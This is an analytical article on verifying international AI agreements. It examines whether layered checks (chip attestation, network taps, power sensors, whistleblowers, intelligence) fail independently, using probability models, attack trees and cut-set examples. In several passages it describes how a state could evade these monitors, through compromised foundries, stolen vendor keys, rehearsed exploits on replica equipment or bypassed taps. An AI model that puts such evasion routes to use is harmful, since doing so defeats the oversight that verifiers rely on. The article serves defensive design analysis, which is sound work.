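# Common-mode failures and the independence assumption in layered AI verification

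## How layered AI verification works and why independence matters to it

AI verification means checking whether a government or company follows agreed rules on how it develops and uses artificial intelligence. Such rules might cap the computing power used to train a model or require safety tests before wide release. The field borrows heavily from arms control. A state that observes a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may fall behind, so states tend to accept limits only when they have some way to detect cheating.

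No international AI agreement with this kind of checking is in force, but interest has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China, which came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, to prepare verification measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that leave the dialogue vulnerable.

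Most published designs combine several kinds of check, such as security features in chips, monitoring devices in data centres, informants and spies, in the hope that a cheater would have to beat them all. How much protection this gives depends on whether one cause can defeat several checks at once.

### Prover, Verifier and the four subgoals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy research institute RAND, gives the most detailed design. It borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party whose AI activity is under scrutiny the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. The Verifier may be a rival government or an international body. The Prover can be a single company, but the hardest case is a state acting together with its chip designers, factories, cloud firms and AI developers, because the Verifier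 then cannot rely on any of them to report honestly.

The scheme starts with declarations. The Prover reports which large AI clusters it owns and what it ran on them, and the Verifier checks that the reports are accurate and complete. Baker and colleagues chose to account for AI chips because the alternatives are worse: electricity has countless other uses, and algorithms take up almost no physical space. They also limit themselves to large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. The Verifier then has four things to establish, which they call subgoals:

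- **1.A:** The declared uses are accurate. The Prover really did the training or deployment that it reported.
- **1.B:** The declared uses comply with the rules. (An honest report can still describe a forbidden model.)
- **2.A:** Known data centres did no large undeclared work on the side.
- **2.B:** There are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

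If all four hold, it follows that every large-scale use of AI chips was compliant.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six verification layers, each a set of similar mechanisms that could check compliance on its own if fully built.

The first uses security features inside the AI chips, which rely on hashes and signing keys. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The Prover can therefore commit to its training records by publishing their hash today and keeping the records secret. When it reveals them next year, anyone can confirm that they are the same records. In practice, the Prover mixes in random data before calculating the hash, so that nobody can test guesses against it. A signing key is a secret number that a person or device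 uses to mark messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the mark, but not to forge it. However, anyone who copies the secret key can sign as its owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a chip that reports its own location, where an adversary who extracts the chip's key can fake the report.

In secure boot, a chip checks the signature on its firmware, the lowest level of its software, at start-up. It runs the firmware only if it was signed with the approving key, which the hardware vendor normally holds. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what hardware or software it is running. Typically the device hashes its own firmware and code and signs the result, and the Verifier compares it with the expected values. The chain must end in a root of trust, the component or key that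 everything else in the chain relies on. On NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, the chain ends in keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

With these tools, the Prover's chips could sign certificates recording which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets both sides send encrypted data to an agreed program on an agreed chip, so a Verifier could test a secret model and learn only the result.

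Network taps form the second layer. A tap copies or fingerprints the data passing over a cable between chips or servers, and the Verifier compares this traffic with what the declared work should have produced. Taps can be added to existing equipment, at least between servers. The volume of data is a serious obstacle. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so taps would have to sample the traffic or process it on the spot.

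The third layer relies on analog sensors that measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The Verifier uses these readings to estimate the total work the chips did. It also re-runs random segments of the declared work on separate, trusted computers to check whether they produce the claimed results. If the declared work is genuine and accounts for roughly all the computing estimated from the sensors, the chips can have done little undeclared work.

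The last three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way to report violations, perhaps with rewards and regular face-to-face contact with the Verifier. In interviews, inconsistent answers may expose a violation that staff did not mean to reveal. National intelligence covers human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, and needs no cooperation from the Prover. All three depend on how many people know what happened. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254, though automation of AI engineering could shrink such teams.

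Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are much more doubtful, because a state can keep a violation away from anyone in the programme, pick loyal staff, or threaten their families. They assume that whistleblowing helps in open settings such as academic research but fails in secret government projects, where a determined state would presumably put its violation.

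### What exists in late 2026

The people-based layers can at least build on working institutions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which dates from 2010, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's routine use of satellite images. Inspectors could also count chips and install cameras now, without any new technology, if a state were willing to let them in. Scher and Thiergart regard such access as a substitute for much of the technology that is missing.

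The technical layers are further behind. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of computation and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. The H100 ships with secure boot and attestation, but Ansari considers them suited to bounded tasks on one chip and not yet to certifying a training run across thousands of chips. Their security record is also poor. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type.

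Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is creating a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Other proposals are still only designs, including the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) and the architecture in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Both try to avoid relying on chips that both sides must trust.

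Data centres already have power meters, and these sensors are enough to spot a large cluster. Telling AI training apart from other heavy computing is harder, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Inference verification means confirming that chips only run finished models and do not train new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for at least one of three things before this method is trusted to slow training substantially: proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-computation of outputs strict enough to hold hidden channels below 0.01 percent of capacity. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions.

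Verification may be tried earlier in export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks for enforcing US export rules first and possibly treaties later, such as short-notice requests to return chips and signal timing to confirm where a chip is. No complete technical layer exists yet, let alone three. At the end of November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

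### Many layers, but one weakest subgoal

If all six layers existed, each layer within a subgoal would add another chance of catching the Prover. To pass off a false declaration, the Prover would have to get past the chip certificates, the taps and the sensors, and also keep everyone who knew about it quiet.

Detection chances combine differently across subgoals, because the Prover can choose which one to violate. A secret training run needs to evade detection at only one subgoal, and a sensible cheater picks the one with the lowest risk. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance at the weakest subgoal. Suppose the layers together catch 99 percent of violations at three subgoals and 60 percent at the fourth. The regime then catches about 60 percent, and improving the first three to 99.9 percent would not change that.

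This is an approximation, as they acknowledge. The Prover may choose a riskier route if the least risky one is too expensive. It may also combine violations that are each too small to notice, such as a little unreported time in declared data centres and a few hidden chips. They suggest a buffer against such combinations, for instance by halving the threshold at each subgoal.

The weakest subgoal in practice is probably 2.B, the search for hidden data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to facilities already being monitored. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although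 it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency should do better. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, the search would only have to cover chips that already existed when the agreement began.

The six layers are less independent at this subgoal, too. On-chip mechanisms would counter a hidden data centre by locking its chips against forbidden work. Baker and colleagues concede that this gives assurance only after someone has located the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, most likely through human sources and satellite images. Because the on-chip layer would probably depend on those sources, it is hard to count as a separate obstacle.

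### The claim of independence

Wasil and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research to explain the case for combining methods. Every slice has holes, but a stack of slices blocks the way as long as the holes do not line up. One evasion technique they list, putting the data centre in a power plant to defeat energy monitoring, suggests how the holes might line up. It would probably also help against infrared imaging, since a power plant already gives off a great deal of heat.

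Harack and colleagues separate two ways of combining checks. In compound verification, one component covers the weakness of another. For instance, Confidential Computing fails if an attacker breaks the chip's root of trust, so the Verifier also monitors the chips physically from factory to installation. The result counts as one stronger mechanism, not two. In parallel verification, separate mechanisms check the same thing, and a cheater must defeat each of them. If the chance of getting past the first is 20 percent and past the second 5 percent, the chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent. Harack and colleagues state that this figure requires the strengths and weaknesses of the two mechanisms to be independent. Without independence, multiplying the two probabilities is not justified.

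Baker and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that states could use "six largely independent verification approaches with substantial redundancy". Their definition of a layer ensures that each one could do the whole job by itself, but not that each would fail independently of the others. Two smoke alarms that share a battery can each protect a house alone, but both stop working if the battery dies.

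Their own analysis includes several dependencies that layers share. The taps and the sensors both send their data to trusted computers for analysis, and a Verifier might well use the same cluster for both. An appendix on security notes that many mechanisms face the same challenges, from the operating system down to the silicon, and that shared solutions may be possible. These would save years of work, but a flaw in one would reach every layer that used it. Some links between layers do help the Verifier, since a state that tampers with chips needs people to do it, and any of them may talk. It is therefore fair to call the layers "largely" independent in the design as drawn, but who builds the parts, holds the keys and knows the secrets will determine how much dependence remains.

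A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several layers fail. In AI verification, the main sources are a chip factory that can alter both the AI chips and the devices monitoring them, signing keys and design flaws that several products share, a control system that lets the Prover falsify many sensor readings at once, and a small group of insiders whom several layers rely on to tell the truth.

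## What independence means and when detection probabilities may be multiplied

### The defence-in-depth argument

Engineers call layered protection defence in depth. The argument for it in AI verification has three premises: each layer has some chance of detecting a violation, the layers fail independently, and adding a layer does not weaken the others. If all three hold, the Verifier can multiply the layers' miss probabilities, where a miss probability is the chance that a layer fails to detect a violation that is taking place. Three layers that each miss 10 percent of violations would then together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. The 10 percent is illustrative, because nobody has measured miss probabilities for real AI verification layers.

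When failure probabilities are multiplied, a little redundancy appears to add a lot of reliability. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes a classic paper by Martin Landau, who held that reliability grows geometrically as redundancy grows arithmetically. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which Jonathan Bendor applies the same arithmetic to a car with two or three separate brake circuits.

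Bendor explains the independence of the circuits by saying that a fault in one does not impair the other. The calculation requires more than that, because a mechanic who fills both circuits with the wrong fluid can disable both without either harming the other. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes cascades, in which one failure induces another, from failures with a common external cause. A cascade violates the premise that layers do not weaken each other, while a common cause violates the premise that they fail independently.

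Some security experts would object even to giving a layer a detection probability, because cheating is deliberate and not random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answer that even when attacks are deliberate, the defender does not know when the next one will come or what form it will take, and probability is the normal way to express such uncertainty. For events that happen once, probability measures strength of belief. They concede that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments, which are also the hardest case in AI verification. A figure such as 0.1 percent is therefore useful for comparing designs rather than for forecasting, since one design may perform better than another across a wide range of assumed values.

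### Three meanings of independence

Littlewood and Strigini complain that early writers on fault-tolerant software used "independent" too loosely. Those writers described independent teams building independent versions of a program, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. Only the last of these uses has a formal definition, and only that one justifies multiplying probabilities.

Two layers, A and B, are **statistically independent** if learning that one missed a violation does not change the chance that the other missed it. In that case, P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses).

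**Conditional independence** means that the same equation holds once some shared fact is fixed. Suppose one factory makes both the AI chips and the network taps. If the factory is honest, the chips and taps may well fail independently. If it has sabotaged both, both miss everything. The Verifier does not know which is true, so it cannot treat the failures as independent. If it learns that the chips missed a violation, sabotage becomes more likely, and so does a miss by the taps.

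**Structural separation** means that two layers share no parts, such as chips, keys, cables or computers. Engineers can check this from drawings, at least in principle, which makes it the easiest of the three to establish. It does not guarantee statistical independence. Baker and colleagues propose running safety tests on the Prover's own chips and repeating them on separate trusted chips as a backup. If both runs used the same questions, a model that hid a dangerous ability on those questions would pass on both sets of chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using different test datasets as well as different machines.

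Redundant components can also be less separate than they appear in the drawings. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. An accident destroyed that part, and the aircraft lost its hydraulics.

Conversely, layers with a common part can still have independent misses. For example, two monitoring devices may share a power supply. A power cut stops both, but the Verifier notices that the data have stopped and investigates, so the cut does not hide anything. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes the similar point that an attack must make the monitors produce plausible false records, not just switch them off.

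Layers that are statistically independent across all violations can be dependent within a selected set of cases. Suppose two independent layers each miss 10 percent of violations. Both layers miss the same violation 1 percent of the time, and those violations are never discovered. At least one layer therefore worked in every known case, and a Verifier who studied only those cases would conclude that each layer catches everything the other misses. The record would show the same pattern if a common weakness had let many more violations past both layers, so it is poor evidence that the layers are independent.

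### What correlation does to the numbers

When two layers have the same miss probability q, a single extra number describes how far they depart from independence:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the layers always miss the same violations. The formula follows from scoring each layer 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The chance that both score 1 is the product of the average scores, q², plus the covariance of the scores, ρq(1 − q).

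With q = 0.1 and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the probability that both layers miss a violation is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7 percent, almost four times the 1 percent that independence would give. Once the first layer has missed a violation, the second misses it 37 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. If the Verifier knows nothing about the correlation, it can only claim that the pair does at least as well as the better layer alone.

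Correlation can arise even between layers that have no parts in common, because some violations are hard for everyone to detect. Littlewood and Strigini show this for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. For one particular attack x, detector A has a probability θ_A(x) of missing it, and B has a probability θ_B(x). They assume that the two misses are independent for that given attack. The next attack is unknown, however, so the defender has to average over all the possible ones:

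P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss probabilities. The covariance is positive when attacks that tend to get past A also tend to get past B.

Suppose half of all violations are crude and half are skilled, and each layer misses 2 percent of the crude ones and 18 percent of the skilled ones, or 10 percent on average. Together the layers miss 0.02² = 0.04 percent of the crude violations and 0.18² = 3.24 percent of the skilled ones, for an average of 1.64 percent. If the second layer instead misses 18 percent of the crude violations and 2 percent of the skilled ones, it still misses 10 percent on average, but the pair misses only 0.36 percent, which is better than the 1 percent expected under independence. The Verifier cannot tell from average scores alone which pair it has. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini want testers to report results by type of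 attack.

A cause that defeats every layer at once has a more drastic effect. Let c be the probability that such a cause is present, for instance that a factory has sabotaged all the monitoring hardware. If the layers are otherwise independent, then n layers all miss with probability c + (1 − c)qⁿ. With c = 2 percent and q = 10 percent, the figures are:

| Number of layers | All miss, no shared cause | All miss, 2% shared cause |
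|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

Adding more layers cannot bring the last column below 2 percent, and improving the layers hardly helps. Halving q to 5 percent lowers the three-layer figure from 2.10 to 2.01 percent, whereas halving c to 1 percent lowers it to 1.10 percent. After the second or third layer, a Verifier with limited money should usually spend it on finding and removing shared causes. Reliability engineers estimate the size of these causes with tools such as the beta-factor model.

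### An opponent who chooses the attack

These averages apply only if violations arrive in a fixed mix, and attackers control the mix, as Littlewood and Strigini note. In the example with crude and skilled violations, a Prover capable of the skilled kind would use nothing else, and the pair with matching weaknesses would miss 3.24 percent of its attempts rather than the average of 1.64 percent. The pair with opposite weaknesses misses 0.36 percent of either kind, so the Prover would gain nothing by switching.

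Littlewood and Strigini call the deliberate choice of opposite weaknesses tailored diversity. It is more demanding than separation, which only isolates the layers from common causes of failure, or forced diversity, in which designers build the layers in different ways without matching them to particular threats. Taps and power sensors could form a tailored pair. A tap on the cables between servers cannot detect work that stays inside one server, but that work draws power. A power sensor may not detect that the Prover has swapped the declared job for another of the same size, but the swap would probably change the traffic between servers.

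An opponent's choices also change what the 2 percent for a shared cause means. A Prover that ordered a factory to sabotage the hardware knows about the sabotage, and it might cheat only when it can evade every layer. Almost all violations that occur would then go undetected. The 2 percent would be the Verifier's chance of facing a Prover with this ability, not the share of violations it misses.

The number of barriers in a stack therefore depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which are at the top of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. Fires or floods at 13 separate sites are nearly independent. Guessing a different password for each server takes about 13 times the effort of guessing one, but an attacker who finds a back door in software that all the servers run needs hardly more effort for 13 than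 for one. If corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the whole set, extra servers make the set less secure because each is another way in.

*A system overview* acknowledges that a state acting as the prover could build replicas of the verification equipment, secretly test attacks on them, and use only the attacks that work reliably.

### Cheaters who must stay hidden

The same draft defends layering by starting from the cheater's need for secrecy, using a model from cryptography. Cryptographers had mostly designed for either a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages, or a malicious party, which may do anything. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell introduced a third kind of opponent in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, one that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where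 exposure is damaging.

In Aumann and Lindell's guarantee, the deterrence factor ε is the minimum probability that honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In their basic protocol, one side prepares two encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it. If one copy is rigged, the check exposes it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With 10 copies, ε rises to 9/10. Aumann and Lindell stress that cheating can still succeed. The guarantee only makes cheating risky, but it allows protocols that are much more efficient than those that fully protect against malicious parties.

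*A system overview* says that a state has no incentive to cheat once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. An attacker that does not mind exposure can keep trying, but a covert one fails if it is detected even once, so it has to get past every layer at every attempt. Suppose that a secret training run lasts 100 days and needs a new deception each day, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success. The run stays hidden with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

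This is a strong argument against attacks that depend on luck, but it multiplies probabilities again, so it holds only if attempts are independent. Rehearsal can remove that independence. If the Prover has perfected an exploit on a replica and is 95 percent sure the real system is identical, the exploit will either work on all 100 days or fail on the first, so the run stays hidden with probability 95 percent. *A system overview* replies that the exploit would have to be one that open testing by friendly attackers had not found, in components that are deliberately simple. That makes a reliable exploit harder to obtain, but it does not make the attempts independent.

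Monitoring equipment can also detect an anomaly without establishing that a party cheated. Aumann and Lindell require that the protocol accuse a party only if that party cheated, but the equipment cannot guarantee this. A hash may fail to match because of a violation, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and a Prover that can plausibly blame a malfunction is less deterred. If equipment flags 90 percent of violations but the Prover can explain away half of the alarms, the effective deterrence factor is only 45 percent. Treating every fault as a violation, however, would soon wreck the agreement. *A system overview* therefore recommends that the parties test for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

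### Random audits

Independence is much easier to obtain when the Verifier creates it with random numbers. In the design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a gateway device hashes all the data that enter and leave a data centre. The Verifier receives only the hashes, while the Prover stores the data. Later the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The hashes bind the Prover to its records before it learns which ones the Verifier will pick, so it cannot keep false records out of the sample.

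If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 0.1 percent of records are false, k = 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. Each challenge misses 99.9 percent of the time, but here the miss probabilities can be multiplied. The result does not depend on the total amount of traffic, which matters for data centres that handle millions of packets a second. If the Prover needs to falsify only 0.01 percent of records, however, the chance of detection with the same 3,200 challenges falls to 27 percent.

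The formula assumes that the device recorded all traffic accurately. If the Prover can run a cable around the device or make it skip certain traffic, the hidden data never enter the pool from which the Verifier draws, and all 3,200 challenges pass. The design therefore assumes that the facility is physically monitored to ensure that all traffic passes through the gateway. With an illustrative 2 percent chance that the Prover has defeated the recording, the probability of detection falls from 96 to 94 percent, and no number of challenges can raise it above 98 percent. Random selection makes the challenges independent of each other, but they all rely on the same recording.

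### Whether an extra layer can weaken the others

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) is the best-known challenge to the idea that more protection does no harm. After the September 11 attacks, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure and gave three reasons, which Farnam Street describes.

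One way redundancy can backfire is through common-mode error, in which an added component causes a failure that destroys the rest. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, take out all the other engines. If each engine fails with probability 10 percent (far too high for real engines, but it simplifies the arithmetic), an aircraft with one engine is lost 10 percent of the time. With two engines the figure is 8.2 percent, with three it is 11.5 percent and with four it is 15.1 percent. The second engine reduces the overall risk, but each one after that increases it, because the added risk of a failure that takes out the other engines exceeds the reduction in the risk of all engines failing separately. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines.

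In AI verification, the equivalent of an engine fire would be a device or person that gives the Prover a way past the other layers. A new monitoring device could offer a route into the network that carries the other monitors' data. New inspectors need access to the data centre, and a bribed one might tamper with equipment from several layers. Guards pose a similar risk. A database cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* attributes 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities to the guards.

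Sagan's other two reasons concern behaviour. People may shirk when they believe that others will do the checking. For example, an intelligence agency might reassign analysts once chips began to report on their own use. People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which Sagan calls overcompensation. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them that a second rubber seal, or O-ring, backed up the first, but the cold had stiffened both seals. Governments that trusted six layers of verification might likewise accept a riskier agreement than they would with two.

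Norman adds that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door. In a data centre, engineers under pressure who had no intention of cheating might bypass a tap that slowed their servers. Frequent bypasses would also give a real cheater an excuse.

The strength of these effects is much less clear. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that Sagan's result on shirking depends on a modelling choice. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. If each extra guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force as a whole does much better and its effectiveness never falls to zero. With a factor of 0.95, the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100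 percent. Bunn found no public data to settle which model is right, and recommended collecting some from mock attacks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms together. Common-mode error, modeled as guards who secretly work for the attackers, made security decline as the guard force grew. Shirking made the decline worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a decline. The model holds the capacity to vet and supervise guards constant as the force expands, so it mainly supports the warning that adding monitors is dangerous without also adding the means to check them.

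Other critics doubt that guards are a good example of redundancy. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considers redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. The objection, as Ghaffarzadegan explains it, is that a single guard cannot necessarily do the whole job, so a second guard is not a spare. This objection applies less to AI verification, because Baker and colleagues define a layer as something that could check compliance alone. Yellman, too, thinks that the pitfalls of redundancy have received too much emphasis.

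Adding people can also reduce the risk from any one of them. Bunn points out that a larger guard force can require two people for every critical task, and that one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. Verifiers could apply the same two-person rule to inspectors and anyone who handles monitoring equipment.

Layers may even strengthen each other, as Baker and colleagues expect. This is most likely between technical layers and layers that rely on people. Suppose that a violation needs five people without any technical layers, but 20 if the Prover also has to alter chips and falsify sensor data. If each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report rises from about 10 to 33 percent. The technical layers would then help to expose the violation even if the Prover defeated them all. But if all 20 people fear the same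 security service, they may all stay silent, and the extra 15 would then add little.

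## Finding single points of failure with attack trees and dependency maps

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook when one team designs the chips, another the taps and another the sensors, because each team mainly studies its own product. Attack trees and dependency maps help find these causes. An attack tree breaks a failure down into its possible causes, and a dependency map shows everything that each layer depends on.

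### Attack trees, fault trees and cut sets

An attack tree is a diagram that divides an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange beforehand for the safe to be installed improperly. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, but this works only if the thief is listening and the owner says the numbers aloud, so an AND gate joins those two conditions.

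Engineers already used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to study accidents. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a small tree with the loss of all on-site direct-current power at the top. Below it, an AND gate joins the failures of two diesel generators and a battery.

For AI verification, the top event would be a violation that no layer detects. An OR gate joins the four subgoals, since the Prover needs to evade detection at only one of them. Under each subgoal, an AND gate joins the layers, because the Prover has to defeat all of them. Each layer has its own OR gate, because there is usually more than one way to defeat a tap or a sensor.

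The most useful result of the analysis is a list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of failures that causes the event at the top of the tree, and it is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) call this a "minimal attack" in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*. Cutting the safe open is a single point of failure because it is a minimal cut set with only one member. Eavesdropping on the owner is a minimal cut set with two members, because the owner must speak and the attacker must be listening.

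The *Fault Tree Handbook* recommends listing the smallest sets first because they are usually the most likely. Analysts often stop at pairs or triples to save computing time, but a set of six components can be as dangerous as a single component if one cause can disable all six. The handbook therefore advises analysts to also examine larger sets whose members seem vulnerable to a common cause.

### Dependency maps

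A tree gives the right answer only if a shared cause appears in it as one event. If an analyst writes "faulty tap processor" under one layer and "faulty sensor processor" under another, the tree contains two events, even if the same factory made both.

To help find common causes of failure, the *Fault Tree Handbook* gives every component a code for its manufacturer, location, energy source and other influences, including humidity, maintenance and the people who operate it. In the code MV2-183, for example, MV2 is a manual valve, and 1, 8 and 3 are its entries in three categories. If the 1 stands for a manufacturer, any other component with a 1 in that position came from the same company. A computer can then search for cut sets whose members all have the same entry in some category. A match shows only that a common cause is possible, so analysts still have to judge whether it is realistic,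 which the handbook calls the most difficult and time-consuming step.

For AI verification, the same information fits in a table with one column for each layer. The example below is invented. "Reference data" means the values that the Verifier checks a layer's readings against.

| | Chip attestation | Network tap | Power sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Foundry F | Foundry F | Foundry F |
| Design source | Chip vendor | Network equipment firm | Meter firm |
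| Keys | Vendor key V | Tap key | Sensor key |
| Software | Vendor firmware | Traffic analysis program | Power analysis program |
| Staff | Vendor's engineers | Tap technicians | Sensor technicians |
| Location | Prover's data centre | Prover's data centre | Prover's data centre |
| Power | Data centre supply | Data centre supply | Data centre supply |
| Data path | Signed report to Verifier | Analysis cluster C | Analysis cluster C |
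| Reference data | Approved firmware hashes | Expected traffic | Expected power draw |

Four rows have repeated entries. The power supply matters little, because the Verifier would notice if all the data stopped. The location would matter if a corrupt guard could let a saboteur reach all the equipment, but we assume here that the guards are reliable. That leaves the foundry and the analysis cluster, which could both falsify results without any visible interruption.

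The map has to trace dependencies beyond brand names to be useful. The three devices in this example come from three different companies, so a list of only those suppliers would show no connection between the devices.

### A worked example with three layers

Suppose these three layers check the same subgoal and can fail in the following ways:

- **Chip attestation** fails if the Prover has the vendor's signing key (V) or has compromised the foundry (F).
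- **The network tap** fails if the Prover tampers with the taps (T), compromises the analysis cluster (C) or has compromised the foundry (F).
- **The power sensor** fails if the Prover tampers with the sensors (S), compromises the analysis cluster (C) or has compromised the foundry (F).

A compromised foundry can hide malicious circuits in all three devices, so F is one event that appears three times. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a layer always detects the violation unless it has failed in one of these ways.

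Write "+" for OR, and put letters side by side for AND. All three layers fail when

(V + F)(T + C + F)(S + C + F)

is true. Multiplying out the last two brackets gives F + C + TS, because a combination such as TF adds nothing once F alone is enough. Multiplying by the first bracket and simplifying in the same way gives

F + VC + VTS

The minimal cut sets are therefore {F}, {V, C} and {V, T, S}. The Prover can defeat the scheme with the foundry alone, with the vendor key and the analysis cluster, or with the vendor key and tampering at both kinds of monitor.

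This example uses invented probabilities of 1 percent for F, 5 percent each for V and C, and 10 percent each for T and S, and assumes that the five events are independent. In the 1 percent of cases where the foundry is compromised, everything fails. In the other 99 percent, the Prover needs V together with either C or both T and S, which has a probability of 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.3 percent. The total probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.003, or about 1.3 percent.

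Taken separately, attestation fails 5.95 percent of the time, and the tap and the sensor each fail 15.4 percent of the time. These rates are correct, but multiplying them gives a joint failure rate of 0.14 percent, about nine times too low, because it treats F as three separate foundries and C as two separate clusters. More generally, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that probabilities calculated gate by gate from the bottom up are unreliable when a tree has shared branches. They instead convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which splits the calculation by whether each event happens, one event at a time, much as the calculation above did first with F.

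The cut sets also show which improvements are worth making. Halving the chance of tampering with the taps and the sensors, from 10 to 5 percent, lowers the failure rate of each of these layers from 15.4 to 10.7 percent, but it lowers the chance that all three layers fail only from 1.29 to 1.26 percent. Halving the risk at the foundry lowers that chance to 0.80 percent.

Using separate foundries changes the tree itself. If foundry F1 makes the AI chips and foundry F2 makes both kinds of monitor, the expression becomes (V + F1)(F2 + C + TS), and no single event defeats all three layers any more. Each foundry is assumed to have a 1 percent chance of compromise. The table compares this with other changes.

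| Design | Smallest cut sets | All three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| One foundry, one analysis cluster | {F} | 1.29% |
| One foundry, two clusters | {F} | 1.10% |
| Two foundries, one cluster | {V, C}, {V, F2}, {F1, C}, {F1, F2} | 0.41% |
| Three foundries, one cluster | {V, C}, {F1, C} | 0.36% |
| Three foundries, two clusters | Sets of three only | 0.14% |

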